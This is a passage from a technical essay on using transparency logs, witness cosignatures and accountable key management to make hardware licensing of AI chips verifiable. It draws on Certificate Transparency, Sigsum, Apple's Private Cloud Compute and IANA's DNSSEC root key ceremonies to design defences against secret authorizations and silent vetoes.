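In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, the receipt that a log returns for a certificate is a signed promise to add it within a set time, traditionally up to 24 hours. The certificate authority can issue the certificate at once, and browsers accept it based on that promise. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a revision of the standard, says that browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that do not appear in a log. A promise does not guarantee this, because it shows only that a log operator agreed to add the certificate.

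Sachde, who proposes protecting log keys with special cloud hardware, says browsers do not check that log operators keep every promise to log a certificate. Browsers trust the operators and, as a safeguard, require two promises per certificate. Sachde warns that more operators would make collusion easier.

If AI chips accepted promises to log, the government with the 52 secret weeks would need one or two log operators to sign 156 promises each and add nothing to their logs. The broken promises would be excellent evidence against the operators, but only the government would have copies, because the secret authorizations would pass only through its own machines. On the web, by contrast, a false certificate usually passes through its victims' browsers, any of which could in principle report a broken promise.

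An inclusion proof under a cosigned tree head makes it harder for the operator to hide an authorization. The operator has to add the authorization to a tree and get a quorum of witnesses to cosign the tree head. Honest witnesses will then refuse to cosign any later tree that omits the entry, so the operator could hide it only by getting enough dishonest witnesses to cosign a separate tree.

Requiring a proof of logging means waiting for the log to add the entry, and Sigsum's design document says that instant certificate issuance is "by design not supported". But logs have become much faster. *The Tuscolo Static CT log* describes a log for web certificates that adds new entries every second. When the log was receiving every certificate from Let's Encrypt, 99% of submissions took no more than 1.04 seconds. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, the announcement of the software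 behind it, describes one feature as a step towards replacing promises to log with proofs checked in the browser.

A ten-second delay is negligible for a weekly authorization, and short even for the hourly batches of per-chip licences described earlier. The more serious drawback is that chips stop if the log fails for long enough or if too many witnesses refuse to cosign. If chips accepted promises instead, a single working log server could keep them running.

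### Checking the proof on the chip

The check is strongest when built into the circuits that already check signatures. In Petrie's security blocks, those circuits use about 9,000 logic gates, nearly the whole block. Petrie gives no figure for hashing, but a compact SHA-256 circuit uses very roughly 10,000 gates. Adding one would about double the size of the block and raise the scheme's share of the chip from 0.5% to around 1%. Control logic and storage for the keys of the log and its witnesses would add a little more.

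The length of the proof depends on what the log records:

| Log contents | Entries | Hashes in a proof | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly authorizations, after ten years | 1,560 | 11 | 352 bytes |
| Per-chip licences, after one day | 2 billion | 31 | 992 bytes |
| Per-chip licences, after five years | 3.65 trillion | 42 | 1,344 bytes |

The block does not have to store these proofs, because it can take in one hash, combine it with the running result, and discard it before taking in the next. A compact circuit might need 2,000 clock cycles per step, so 31 steps would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at 1 gigahertz. If each of a chip's 1,000 circuits received its own 992-byte proof twice a day, the chip would take in about 2 megabytes a day, which is trivial for an AI chip.

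The block must also check the log's signature and the witnesses' signatures. With a quorum of two witnesses, that makes three more signature checks, which the existing circuit can do one after another. But Sigsum uses the Ed25519 signature scheme, while Petrie's main design uses ECDSA. The operator of a chip log should choose one scheme for everything, because a second signature circuit would probably add more hardware than the hashing does.

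Every block should have its own checker, even though a single checker for the whole chip would be cheaper. The government in the example already has valid signatures, so it only has to defeat the logging check. Its engineers could defeat a single checker by altering one spot on each chip, but with a checker in every block, they would face the same problem as a thief who wants to run the chip without any signatures.

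Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip's small control processors, could also check proofs, but it has the same weakness, since whoever can sign firmware updates can also remove the check. It would still be a reasonable first step because it could reach the market years before new circuits. Petrie mentions that Nvidia's chips already contain processors that could pass licences to the blocks, and these could check proofs as well. In 2026, Sigsum released a C library whose main checking functions are meant for small embedded systems of this kind.

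Even a check in every block fails if the manufacturer leaves it out of some chips. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. That would catch a change to the whole production run, but probably not a separate batch made for one government. The check also doesn't protect chips built before it existed, or protect against a second key hidden in the circuit. The rules about which log and witnesses to trust have to last as long as the chip. If a chip requires two out of three particular witnesses, and two of those organizations close down, the chip stops working permanently unless its designers have provided a way to replace them.

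### A device that signs only what is in the log

If an intruder takes over the computer that an ordinary hardware security module is plugged into, they cannot copy the key, but they can make the module sign anything. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype that fixes this weakness. Möller, who works at the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik, built it on the TKey, a small USB security device that can run custom programs.

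The signer first signs the statement with an ordinary "submit key" and logs it in Sigsum, then gives the device the statement and its proof of logging. The device checks the proof against a trust policy and, if it is valid, signs the statement with a different key that never leaves the device. The signer can set the device to wait for someone to touch it before it signs, so that a remote intruder cannot get the final signature. Users see only a normal signature and do not need to know that a log exists. Möller had in mind systems such as Secure Boot, which checks signatures when a computer starts and is unlikely to support logs soon.

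The program is 80,500 bytes and runs in 128 kibibytes of memory. One ECDSA signature takes about 15 seconds, including checking the proof. *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (Möller, 2026) says the check takes 20 seconds or more, depending on the number of cosignatures. Sigsum released the finished tool as version 1.0.0 in June 2026.

This design is attractive for AI chips because Petrie's circuits could stay as they are and check an ordinary ECDSA signature. Each signature takes 15 seconds to make, which is fast enough for three a week. But signing 2 billion licences a day would keep about 350,000 devices busy around the clock, although Möller mentions that the makers of the TKey are working on much faster hardware.

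A bigger problem is that the log contains the statement and the submit key's signature, but not the signature that the chips accept. In the example of the 52 secret weeks, outsiders would see 156 authorizations in the log and know that the pause was a sham. But they could not run their own machines, because the signers could give the signatures that chips accept to the favoured government alone. Signers could promise to publish those signatures too, but that would again be voluntary.

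The way the device generates its key also causes a problem when keys are wired into chips. The device derives the key from its built-in secret, the program, the trust policy and the list of submit keys. This prevents anyone from quietly swapping in a policy with sham witnesses while keeping the same key. But replacing a witness or fixing a bug also produces a new key, which existing chips would not recognize. Möller advises users to generate all the submit keys they may need in advance and keep some spares in a safe.

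The same is true if the device breaks. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the authorization key in several places, because chips would stop permanently if every copy were lost. The TKey is designed so that the key can't be copied to another device, so each signer would need several devices from the start, and the chips would have to accept a signature from any of them.

The simplest way for C to defeat the scheme is to generate a key on a laptop, claim publicly that it is in a TKey, and sign whatever it likes. Möller's wish list for the hardware includes a way to prove to outsiders that a key is in such a device, running the right program. Until that exists, the signers could generate their keys in front of observers from rival governments, who would inspect the device and write down its public key before anyone sends the key to the chip factory. The device would then be a useful defence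 against hackers, but a weaker one against signers who want to cheat.

### Checking in the data centre's software

Data centres could also do the check themselves. The program that passes authorizations to the chips would discard any that lacked a proof of logging. The chips would need no new circuits beyond those for checking signatures, and the program would be easy to update. But the data centre's owner controls the program and can replace it with one that skips the check, as the favoured government would.

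Such a check becomes more useful if somebody outside the data centre can confirm what software is running and has a reason to care. Apple built a system of this kind to process requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's own account from 2024, explains how a phone decides whether to trust a server:

1. Apple enters the hash of every piece of software that runs on its servers in a public, append-only log.
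2. When a server starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads. The server can then send phones a signed statement of those hashes, called an attestation.
3. The phone checks that the attestation comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes match a release in the log.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the user's request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.

A server running unlogged software therefore receives nothing it can read. Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, so that security researchers can look for problems. The log determines which software they will inspect, but a bad release could handle requests for weeks before they see it.

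Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes extending the system to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware the system uses. For the components that could leak the most, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so that one dishonest vendor could not fake it. This is the nearest large-scale precedent for AI chips, because it combines Nvidia hardware with a rule against sending work to unlogged software.

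Users still have to trust Apple in several ways. Mortensen (2025), who runs a company that sells a similar service, points out in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple controls the supply chain and inspects the servers when they arrive, and that the attestation is worth little if somebody mishandled the keys behind it. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking. A log entry shows only that Apple published a program's hash, so somebody still has to read the program to check what it does.

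The phone's owner wants the check to work because it protects the owner's data, but the owner of an AI chip may want it to fail. Customers of commercial clouds could copy the phone's rule and send work only to data centres whose attested software requires proof of logging, which would put some pressure on companies. A government training its own model in its own data centre has no outside customers who could withhold work, so in the case of the 52 secret weeks the check has to be on the chip.

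## Recording a signature that was withheld

A chip can reject an authorization that nobody logged, but it can't force a signer to log a decision not to sign. In the eight-entry log of the soft pause, A and B have signed for week three and C has not. Readers of the log can tell that a ninth entry is missing only if they knew in advance when C's signature was due.

### Giving every signature a slot

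The signers can solve this by logging a schedule before the scheme starts, with one slot per signer per week (156 slots a year) and a deadline for each slot. Suppose signatures are due by noon UTC on the Thursday before the week they cover. If C withholds its signature for week three, anyone with a copy of the log can see after that deadline that the slot is empty, without C having to admit anything.

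Ethereum already works this way. Its validators are participants who have put down a deposit, and a public lottery picks one of them to propose a block of transactions in each 12-second slot. If no block arrives, the other validators move on and the slot stays empty permanently. Anyone can look up which validator should have filled it, but not why it is empty. The validator's machine may have been off, or the block may have arrived too late for the others to build on it.

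The randomness network drand also has a timetable but treats gaps differently. A group of organizations called the League of Entropy jointly signs a numbered round every few seconds, and each signature yields an unpredictable random number. Anyone with a clock can work out which round is due. If too few members are online, the rounds stop, and when enough members return, they quickly produce the missed rounds. Someone who downloads the whole series a month later will find every round and no sign of the interruption.

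A log for AI chips should keep its gaps visible, as Ethereum does. If C signs for week three on Friday, the log should accept the signature, because the chips need it, but readers must be able to see that it was late. The witnesses' timestamps show this. At each deadline, the log operator should also add a signed entry for every empty slot, such as "nothing received from C for week three". Without this marker, a reader would have to download the whole log to confirm that C's signature was missing. The marker is only the operator's claim, but the operator has to make it at the deadline and can't revise it later.

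### The duty to refuse in writing

An empty slot doesn't clearly record a decision, so the treaty or law that sets up the signers should require them to fill every slot with either an authorization or a refusal statement. C's refusal for week three could follow the format of the sample authorization, with "refusal" as its type and the treaty article that lets C decline to sign as its legal basis.

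C has to write down its reasons by the same Thursday, before it sees how people react, even if the reasons stay sealed for six months. C may change its mind and sign on Saturday, but that authorization should have a new sequence number and include the hash of the refusal it replaces. If an authorization for week three turns up without that hash, either C has been signing in secret or someone else has its key.

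The duty to record a withheld signature is much harder to enforce than the duty to log authorizations. Chips reject an unlogged authorization, but if C withholds its signature, they stop on Monday whether or not C has filed its statement. Designers could change that by letting chips run on A's and B's signatures plus proof that the log had marked C's slot as empty. C could then halt the chips only by refusing openly. However, anyone who cut C's connection before the deadline could override its veto, and a government that wanted to keep computing during a pause would have a strong reason to try. That risk is probably too great for a scheme meant to make stopping possible, so enforcement is left to the law and public embarrassment.

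### Silence and lost messages

Suppose C says it submitted its signature on Wednesday, and the log operator says nothing arrived. One of them may be lying, or the network between them may have failed. Buterin has called this problem speaker-listener fault equivalence, because a speaker who stays silent looks the same to everyone else as a listener who pretends not to hear. He applied it to blockchains in *The governance / fairness tradeoff in Casper*. If a majority of validators block every message from the minority, the record looks the same as if the minority had gone offline through its own fault.

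Better cryptography can't show outsiders whether a participant withheld a message. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Vigil* by comparing two histories. In one, a dishonest participant sends nothing to a group. In the other, the participant is honest, but the group's members discard its messages and claim they never arrived. Nobody outside the group can tell which happened, because nobody can observe a connection between two other parties. The proof holds even if the network never loses a message, as long as the group is small enough that its members could all be lying. The solutions are to have more recipients than could plausibly be lying, or to have someone trustworthy watch the connection.

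*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system built around the same limit. Every participant keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and others check that log against a reference copy of the software. The checkers "expose" a participant when they have proof that it sent something a correct participant never would. If it has merely failed to answer, they only "suspect" it until it answers.

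Their toy example is a server with 10 units of storage to hand out. If it grants 8 to one client and 5 to another at the same time, the clients can expose it by comparing its signed replies. If it ignores a client's request, the client can't prove it, because the request may have been lost or delayed. In the same way, a refusal from C for week three and a secret authorization for the same week would together expose C, while an empty slot would only make C a suspect.

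PeerReview puts some pressure on suspects. A participant who gets no answer passes the message to a group assigned to watch the silent party, and the group delivers it again. The others can stop dealing with the silent party until it responds. For a chip log, A could post a challenge on Thursday afternoon asking C to sign, refuse or explain, and several organizations could deliver it by separate routes, including a courier to C's offices. C's staff could then reply even if its server had crashed, and if C signed for the courier's envelope but didn't answer, it could not plausibly blame the network. But A and B can't stop dealing with C while they wait, because the chips need C's signature.

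PeerReview also detects only violations of explicit rules. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network that lets members choose how much space to contribute. Someone who contributes nothing is a freeloader but hasn't broken any rule, so the system can't expose them. Likewise, if C may refuse for any reason, no refusal counts as a violation, but if the treaty says that C must sign unless it cites one of five listed dangers, a refusal that cites none of them is a provable breach. PeerReview couldn't check whether a cited danger is real, because it works by rerunning a server's software to see what the server should have done, and a council meeting can't be rerun.

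Repeated silence is easier to judge. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) showed that, for standard designs, a blockchain can identify the participants who stalled it only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half the participants are dishonest. Part of their method is to count the periods in which a majority blames a given participant. A majority never blames an honest participant when the network is working, so anyone a majority blames in most periods must be at fault.

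The same reasoning applies loosely to C. If its slot is empty in six weeks out of ten, and everyone accepts that its connection was down in at most four of them, then C must have chosen to stay silent in at least two. By then the world's AI chips would have been idle for up to six weeks, so such evidence is more useful to a later inquiry than to people waiting for an answer.

### Logging requests as well as licences

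Per-chip licences have no timetable, because circuits ask for them as they need them. If the signer ignores a customer's requests, the log simply contains fewer licences, as it would if the customer had switched some machines off. A refusal leaves a trace only if the request is also in the log. In effect, each logged request opens a slot of its own:

1. The customer collects the nonces from its circuits and logs a batch, consisting of a hash of all the requests and a commitment to their number.
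2. The signer has a fixed time to answer, say an hour.
3. The signer logs how many requests it granted and how many it refused, again as commitments that auditors can open, with a refusal statement covering the latter.
4. Any request that the signer has neither granted nor refused by the deadline counts as unanswered, and the customer can log a challenge.

The deadline must be much shorter than the life of a licence. In Petrie's example, each circuit gets two licences a day, so a signer who took a day to answer could stop a data centre without refusing anything.

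A customer with 100,000 chips of 1,000 circuits each would make about 8.3 million requests an hour. If the signer granted 8.2 million and refused none, about 100,000 requests would be unaccounted for, enough to stop about 100 chips. Auditors could detect this gap from the totals alone. They would need the same records to test whether a signer was treating some customers worse than others, because a list of granted requests gives little information about who was refused.

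Sending requests through the log also solves much of the speaker-listener problem. In PeerReview, the recipient of every message returns a signed acknowledgement, and the sender reports any that fails to arrive. Here the witnesses' cosignatures show that the request was public at a given time, so a signer whose job includes reading the log can't claim that it never arrived. The signer can also deposit its licences with the auditors, who already store the batches, so that the customer can't pretend to have received nothing. Nobody else can use a deposited licence, because it works only for the circuit that requested it.

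A customer might log requests for chips that don't exist, to make the signer look obstructive. The signer should refuse these requests, and an auditor with access to a chip registry can check the reason for each refusal. Smugglers are unlikely to log their requests, but if the rules forbid the signer from answering unlogged requests, smugglers must either leave a record or go without a licence.

### Knowing whose signature is missing

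Slots are of little use if readers can't tell who filled them, which can happen when several parties sign together, as Petrie recommends for guarding the authorization key. In a threshold signature scheme, a group shares one key, and any large enough subset of the group can produce a signature. That signature may be single and short, which suits a tiny circuit that has to check it.

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, distinguish private schemes, whose signatures reveal nothing about who took part, from accountable ones, whose signatures identify every participant. A private scheme suits a company that splits its website's key across several machines and doesn't want attackers to know how many they must break into. An accountable scheme suits a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer and someone may later need to know which three did.

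drand's signatures are of the private kind. The combined signature for a round is the same whichever members contributed, so a member could miss every round for a year without leaving a trace in the published series. If chips required two of three bodies and used such a scheme, C could stop signing in January and the log would look no different. If chips required all three, a week without C would produce no combined signature at all, and the public couldn't see that A and B had been willing to sign.

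The simplest accountable scheme is a list of separate signatures, which Bitcoin transactions with several approvers commonly use. Boneh and Komlo point out that the list's size and checking time grow with the number of signers. That matters for a group of hundreds, but three 64-byte signatures take up only 192 bytes. Buterin's soft pause is already accountable because it uses three separate signatures, and there is little reason to give that up.

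Boneh and Komlo's own proposal lets the public check that enough members signed without seeing who they were, while anyone with a secret tracing key can identify them. In the basic version, the members produce an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid. The tracing key decrypts the signature. The scheme becomes accountable if that key is published and private if it is destroyed. The key can also be split among several parties so that none of them can trace signatures alone.

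This might work well inside one of the three bodies. For example, C's council could have five members who would face pressure at home if their votes were public, and courts in several countries could hold parts of the tracing key. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the original scheme for assuming that both the tracer and the combiner, which assembles the members' contributions, are honest. A more basic limitation for withheld signatures is that tracing starts from a signature, so if too few council members sign, there is nothing to trace.

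Even an accountable signature doesn't record refusals. If two of three signatures are enough and only A and B are listed, C may have objected, or A and B may just have signed first. Each body should therefore fill its own slot under its own name, even when the chips already have all the signatures they need.

### Week three without C

It is just after noon on Thursday. A and B have signed for week three, C's slot is empty, and the chips need all three signatures to run past midnight on Sunday. The cause might be an outage, in which C's council approved the authorization but a flood in its server room has stopped it from signing. It might be a silent veto, in which the council decided against signing and nobody filed a refusal. Or C might have signed on Wednesday and submitted the signature to a log whose operator discarded it.

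If there is only one log, all three events leave the same record. The public can conclude that no signature from C was in the log by the deadline and that the chips will stop unless one appears, but it can't conclude that C refused to sign.

A rejected entry is the most worrying possibility, because chips that require proof of logging give the log operator an unintended veto, while C gets the blame. Witnesses could do the same by refusing to cosign. C could publish its signature on its own website, and anyone could check that it was genuine. But a signature doesn't show when it was made, so C might have refused to sign for the week and then signed on Friday, after the outcry.

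Receipts like those in Certificate Transparency don't solve this. Nobody can use them to frame an honest log, as Hicks explains, but an operator who wants to keep C out can avoid giving one. Buterin suggested a similar receipt for validators, a signed "yes, got it", and acknowledged that dishonest validators would have to leave requests for it unanswered, which would at least make them look much more suspicious.

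Several logs are more useful than one. Suppose C must submit each entry to five logs run by organizations in different countries, and chips accept a proof from any one of them. At the deadline, each operator signs a statement saying whether C's entry has arrived. In *Cadence* (2026), a blockchain design, validators cast signed votes of this kind about every proposal they were due to receive.

| What happened | One log | Five logs |
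|---|---|---|
| Outage at C | Empty slot | Empty slot in all five |
| Silent veto | Empty slot | Empty slot in all five |
| One log rejected C's entry | Empty slot | Empty slot in one, C's signature in four |

How much readers can infer depends on how many operators they think might lie. If at most two might lie and all five report an empty slot, at least three are telling the truth, so C can't credibly claim that it submitted its signature to every log and they all rejected it. Cheng and colleagues likewise count complaints of silence once they outnumber the possible liars, provided that messages would otherwise have arrived on time.

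If four logs have the signature, the chips can run and the public knows that C signed. Outsiders can't tell whether the fifth operator rejected the entry or C skipped that log to discredit it. But the log is supposed to accept a valid authorization from anyone, so anyone can copy C's entry from one of the other logs and submit it. If a dozen unrelated people try and all report that the operator rejected it, C is no longer the likely culprit.

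Suppose instead that two logs have the signature and three don't. C certainly signed, because anyone can check its signature, but the two operators might have backdated the entry to help C. *Cadence* requires one more vote on each side than there could be liars to prove that a message reached some honest validators in time and not others. With two possible liars, C would need three statements of each kind, and therefore at least six logs.

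Lost messages can also make honest parties look guilty. Cheng and colleagues found that when 2% of messages were lost, 91.2% of honest participants were wrongly accused under a rule that required just one more complaint than the maximum possible number of liars. Requiring complaints from more than half of all participants cut this to 0.002%. C's task is much easier because it has days to submit one small file. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of failing, five attempts all fail about three times in a billion, so C could not plausibly blame ordinary packet loss, though it could blame a severed cable.

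A signer could also cause confusion by submitting an entry two seconds before a noon deadline, so that some logs record it as on time and others as late. In his 2020 talk *Beyond 51% attacks*, Buterin proposed staggered deadlines for a similar problem with blocks. The scheme assumes that no message takes longer than ten minutes. Observers count C's entry as on time if they receive it by noon. Logs accept and sign it until 12:10, and observers accept a copy with a log's signature until 12:20. If even one observer has the entry by noon and passes it on, an honest log will sign it in time and everyone else will receive the signed copy before their own deadline. This works only for people who are online at the time. Anyone who checks a year later has to rely on what those people recorded.

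None of this distinguishes an outage from a silent veto, since both leave five empty slots. C could help by sending every log a short message each hour, signed with the same hardware security module that signs authorizations. If those messages kept arriving all Thursday morning, the flood probably doesn't explain the empty slots. If they stopped on Wednesday night, an outage is more likely, although C could have stopped them deliberately.

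*SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme that makes that trick costly by penalizing every network failure, including a validator's first. A validator counts as having a network failure only if it has lost contact with many others. Similar penalties would make signers pay for faking an outage, but governments might be reluctant to host a body that is fined even for accidental outages, such as those caused by a flooded server room. Buterin raised the same concern about blockchains, where participation is voluntary and validators who expect to lose money through no fault of their own will leave.

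The gap between the deadline and the shutdown may be more useful than any penalty. It gives C three and a half days from Thursday noon to repair its server, borrow a connection, or send someone to a log operator's office with the signature on a memory stick. Most outages will be over by then. If C has received the challenge and said nothing, and the slot is still empty on Monday morning, most people will reasonably treat its silence as a veto, even though nobody can prove it was one.

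## Recording changes to the keys and to the code that checks them

A and B could restart the chips without C if they could change the rules the chips follow. They might lower the quorum from three signatures to two, or replace C's key with one of their own. Every later authorization would be valid and logged, and nobody would have misused an existing key. The log therefore has to cover changes to the keys, and to any software that checks them, as strictly as it covers authorizations.

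### Which changes need an entry

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after the key at the top of the internet's naming system. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020) lists the events that its staff must record, including the generation, backup, recovery and destruction of keys, changes to staff credentials, and signing requests that fail. A chip log needs a similar list:

| Change | What someone could do if nobody recorded it |
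|---|---|
| Creation | Keep a spare key that nobody knows about |
| Activation | Start signing with a key before others have checked it |
| Rotation (a new key replaces an old one) | Swap C's key for one that A controls |
| Revocation | Pass off a stolen key as a good one |
| Backup | Give a friendly government a copy of the key |
| Destruction | Announce that an old key is gone and keep it |
| New signer | Add a fourth body, D, whose signature can replace C's |
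| Quorum change | Let chips run on A's and B's signatures alone |

The entries for backup and destruction are the weakest, because nobody can prove that no other copy of a key exists. Each entry can still list the device, the people present and a hash of any film of the event, so that investigators have something to check if a copy turns up later.

IANA keeps its audit logs offline, and only cleared staff can open them directly, though it publishes a good deal of information after each signing. A chip log should publish the entries themselves, because the signers' own staff are among the people outsiders need to check.

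### Replacing keys that are fixed in the circuit

Petrie wires the public keys into the circuit because writing them in after manufacture would allow mistakes and sabotage, but wired-in keys can't be replaced later.

Petrie's separate keys for separate batches of chips limit the damage if a key is stolen. But the weekly authorizations are meant to work on every chip, and with separate keys each batch needs its own authorization. If one batch were in a single country's military data centres, the signers could renew that batch and let the others stop working.

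Delegation solves both problems. C would use its wired keys only to appoint a working key, here called C-1, and would use the working key for everything else:

```
C's wired key, batch 1 --+
C's wired key, batch 2 --+--> "C-1 may sign for C, weeks 1 to 26"
C's wired key, batch 3 --+

C-1 -------------------------> "All chips may run in week 2"
```

The chip uses the key in its circuit to check the delegation to C-1, then uses C-1 to check the authorization. One weekly signature from C again works for all three batches. The signature circuit has to do more checks, but C's wired keys can stay in a vault for most of the year, and C can replace C-1 without changing any chips. The log also has to contain each delegation in full, and chips should reject any delegation that comes without a proof of logging. Otherwise C could secretly appoint a second working key for batch 2 alone.

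An expiry date is useful only if the chip has access to the current date. Chips in Buterin's scheme have to track it anyway, but Petrie's security blocks don't. The proof of logging can supply it. Each licence contains a nonce that the block has just generated, so no tree head that covers the licence can be older than the nonce. Suppose a thief signs a licence with a key that expired in week 26 and logs it in week 40. The witnesses' timestamps will fall in week 40, so the block can reject the licence. This works as long as a quorum of witnesses is honest about the time.

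Outsiders also need a public register of which keys govern which chips. Before shipping a batch, the manufacturer would log the number of chips, their serial numbers, the hashes of the wired keys and the quorum built into the circuit. When laboratories image a sample of chips, as Petrie suggests, they can compare the keys they find with the register. (A key deliberately hidden from such an inspection is a harder problem.)

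Delegations can also limit the number of signatures. In *Keys in the Clouds*, Kurnikov, Mannan and colleagues (2018) built a key store inside a protected area of a server's processor. An owner can let someone else use a key for a set time or number of uses without giving them the key itself, and can look up every use afterwards. C could let a deputy sign three times while its director is ill. The store made about 6,000 signatures a second on one desktop PC, so four such machines could roughly keep up with 2 billion licences a day. But the record of uses is for the key's owner, so the public would still depend on the transparency log.

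### How the internet changes its root key

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Computers called resolvers look up the names, and many check signatures on the answers under a standard called DNSSEC. Those signatures lead back to one root key, and every resolver that checks them must already have the public half of that key. DNSSEC also uses delegation. About four times a year, IANA's staff use the root key to sign the working keys that Verisign, an American company, will use for the next three months.

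They do this in a filmed ceremony. The private key is in a hardware security module, and using the key takes three of seven smartcards. The cardholders are volunteers from outside IANA, Verisign and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names. Another seven people hold cards for recovering the backup, which takes five of those cards. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* gives the same numbers for the current rules.

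IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* is the public file on a ceremony held in El Segundo, California, in February 2025. Anyone can download the footage from three audit cameras, the script with handwritten notes from the day, and the logs of the signing computer and the security module. The file also includes the computer's operating system and its hash, so outsiders can examine the software that handled the key. IANA was replacing the root key at the time, and two of the three signing logs are for signatures that would let it undo the change. Chip signers should also log such fallback signatures, since a chip would accept them like any others.

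The pandemic led IANA to sign further ahead than usual. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, the public list of all the ceremonies, shows that the ceremony of April 2020 and the next one, in February 2021, each produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. IANA's rules allow this in an emergency, with the extra signatures kept in secure storage until they are due. This was sensible, but a similar stockpile would defeat a pause on AI chips. If chips required recent cosignatures, their signers couldn't sign in advance and would need several places from which they could sign during a lockdown.

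#### The replacements of 2018 and 2026

IANA has replaced the root key only twice. It planned the first replacement for October 2017. In the months before, resolvers had begun to report which keys they held, and the reports were confusing: some named keys that the root had never used, and others alternated between the old key and the new one. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the organizations managing the key postponed the change for a year to find out why. They used the time to contact software developers and network operators who had missed the new key. The switch took place in October 2018 and caused a few disruptions, which the affected organizations could have prevented by preparing better.

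For the second replacement, IANA published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before switching to it on 11 October 2026. ICANN said that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had added it. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was investigating reports of problems on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

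Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the early complaints. An administrator found that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so e-mail got stuck. The owner of an Asus router reported that its firmware contained only the old key.

IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it in April, a day before it generates the next one. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still hold the first root key, even though IANA revoked it in 2019.

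AI chips could avoid the problem that left mail servers stuck, because a chip that receives C's delegation with each authorization has nothing to update. A key that IANA created in 2023 is a more worrying precedent. IANA retired it unused because the modules that held it were nearing the end of their manufacturer's support. If a key for AI chips were retired for the same reason, a factory might already have wired it into several hundred thousand chips. Manufacturers should probably wait to build in a new key until the signers have backed it up and tested the backup on hardware with years of support left.

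### Having the old keys approve the new ones

The Update Framework is an open standard for protecting software updates when attackers may have stolen some of the keys. Its most important file, the root file, lists the current keys and sets how many must sign. Before version 8 of this file can replace version 7, it needs signatures from a quorum of the keys listed in version 7 and a quorum of those listed in version 8. The old keys' signatures show that the previous holders agreed to the change, and the new keys' signatures show that the new holders have their keys, which guards against a typing error that locks everybody out. A computer that has been offline for years checks the signatures on each version it missed, in order.

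For the soft pause, version 1 would list A, B and C with a quorum of three. A and B couldn't lower the quorum to two on their own, because version 1's rule would require C's signature on version 2. If the quorum were already two, A and B could remove C at any time. The quorum for changing the rules should therefore be at least as high as the quorum for running the chips.

The drawback is that if C loses its keys or its host government seizes them, nobody can appoint a successor and the chips stop permanently. A lower quorum for replacing signers would prevent this, but it would also let A and B end a pause against C's will. It seems better to keep the higher quorum and have C store backups of its keys in several countries, much as IANA does with its seven recovery cards.

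The same procedure could replace a log or witness that closes down, provided a quorum of the old witnesses cosigns the new list. Without that requirement, the signers could appoint sham witnesses and then sign whatever they liked.

A normal computer stores the number of the latest version it has accepted and rejects earlier ones. Petrie's blocks can't do this because they lose all their data at power-off. After a restart, a block would accept an old version again, including any keys in it that thieves have since stolen. Each version therefore needs an expiry date, which the chip can compare with the witnesses' timestamps.

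### Letting key owners spot a replacement

In encrypted messaging, the provider's server tells Alice's phone which public key belongs to Bob. A dishonest provider could give her its own key instead, read her messages and pass them on to Bob. Key transparency makes this hard to hide. In CONIKS, a 2015 design from a group led by Marcela Melara at Princeton, the provider regularly signs the root of a tree of every user's current key. Alice's phone checks that the key it received is in the tree, and Bob's phone checks that the tree still has his correct key. The username determines the position in the tree, so the provider can't list a second key for Bob somewhere else.

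WhatsApp introduced a directory of this kind in 2023, and its app can check a contact's key automatically. Apple and Signal have deployed the technique too, according to *Building a Transparent Keyserver* by Valsorda, a cryptography engineer. Valsorda chose a simpler method for a small directory of encryption keys. The server adds an entry to an ordinary transparency log each time a user sets a key. Users run a program that reads the whole log and shows every key ever listed under their address. With the original program, the server could hide a new key by sending users an old tree head. Valsorda fixed this with about 15 lines of code that check the witnesses' timestamps.

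The simple method suits chips. Even with 20 batches and three signers, there would be only 60 wired keys, so C's staff could read the entire register each morning. Valsorda had to disguise users' e-mail addresses, but the chip register would not need to disguise the signers' names, which are already public.

C knows whether it has created a new key, just as Bob knows whether he has bought a new phone. This makes C the best judge of entries in its own name, but it doesn't help if C is cheating. A and B would then need some other reason to object, such as a missing film or a delegation that covers only one batch.

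### Waiting periods and stolen keys

Most DNS resolvers accept a new root key only after they have seen it, with a valid signature from the old key, for 30 days. If someone steals the old key and uses it to introduce a key of their own, the wait gives the rightful owner a month to notice and revoke the stolen key. It doesn't delay planned replacements, because IANA publishes its keys long in advance.

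After a theft, however, the owner is the one who needs to act quickly. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) allows 48 hours to produce a temporary key, then gives network operators at least 30 days' notice before the switch. A ceremony for a permanent key must follow within 90 days. If staff have to make the temporary key outside the secure facility, IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* still requires them to film the event and sign statements about it.

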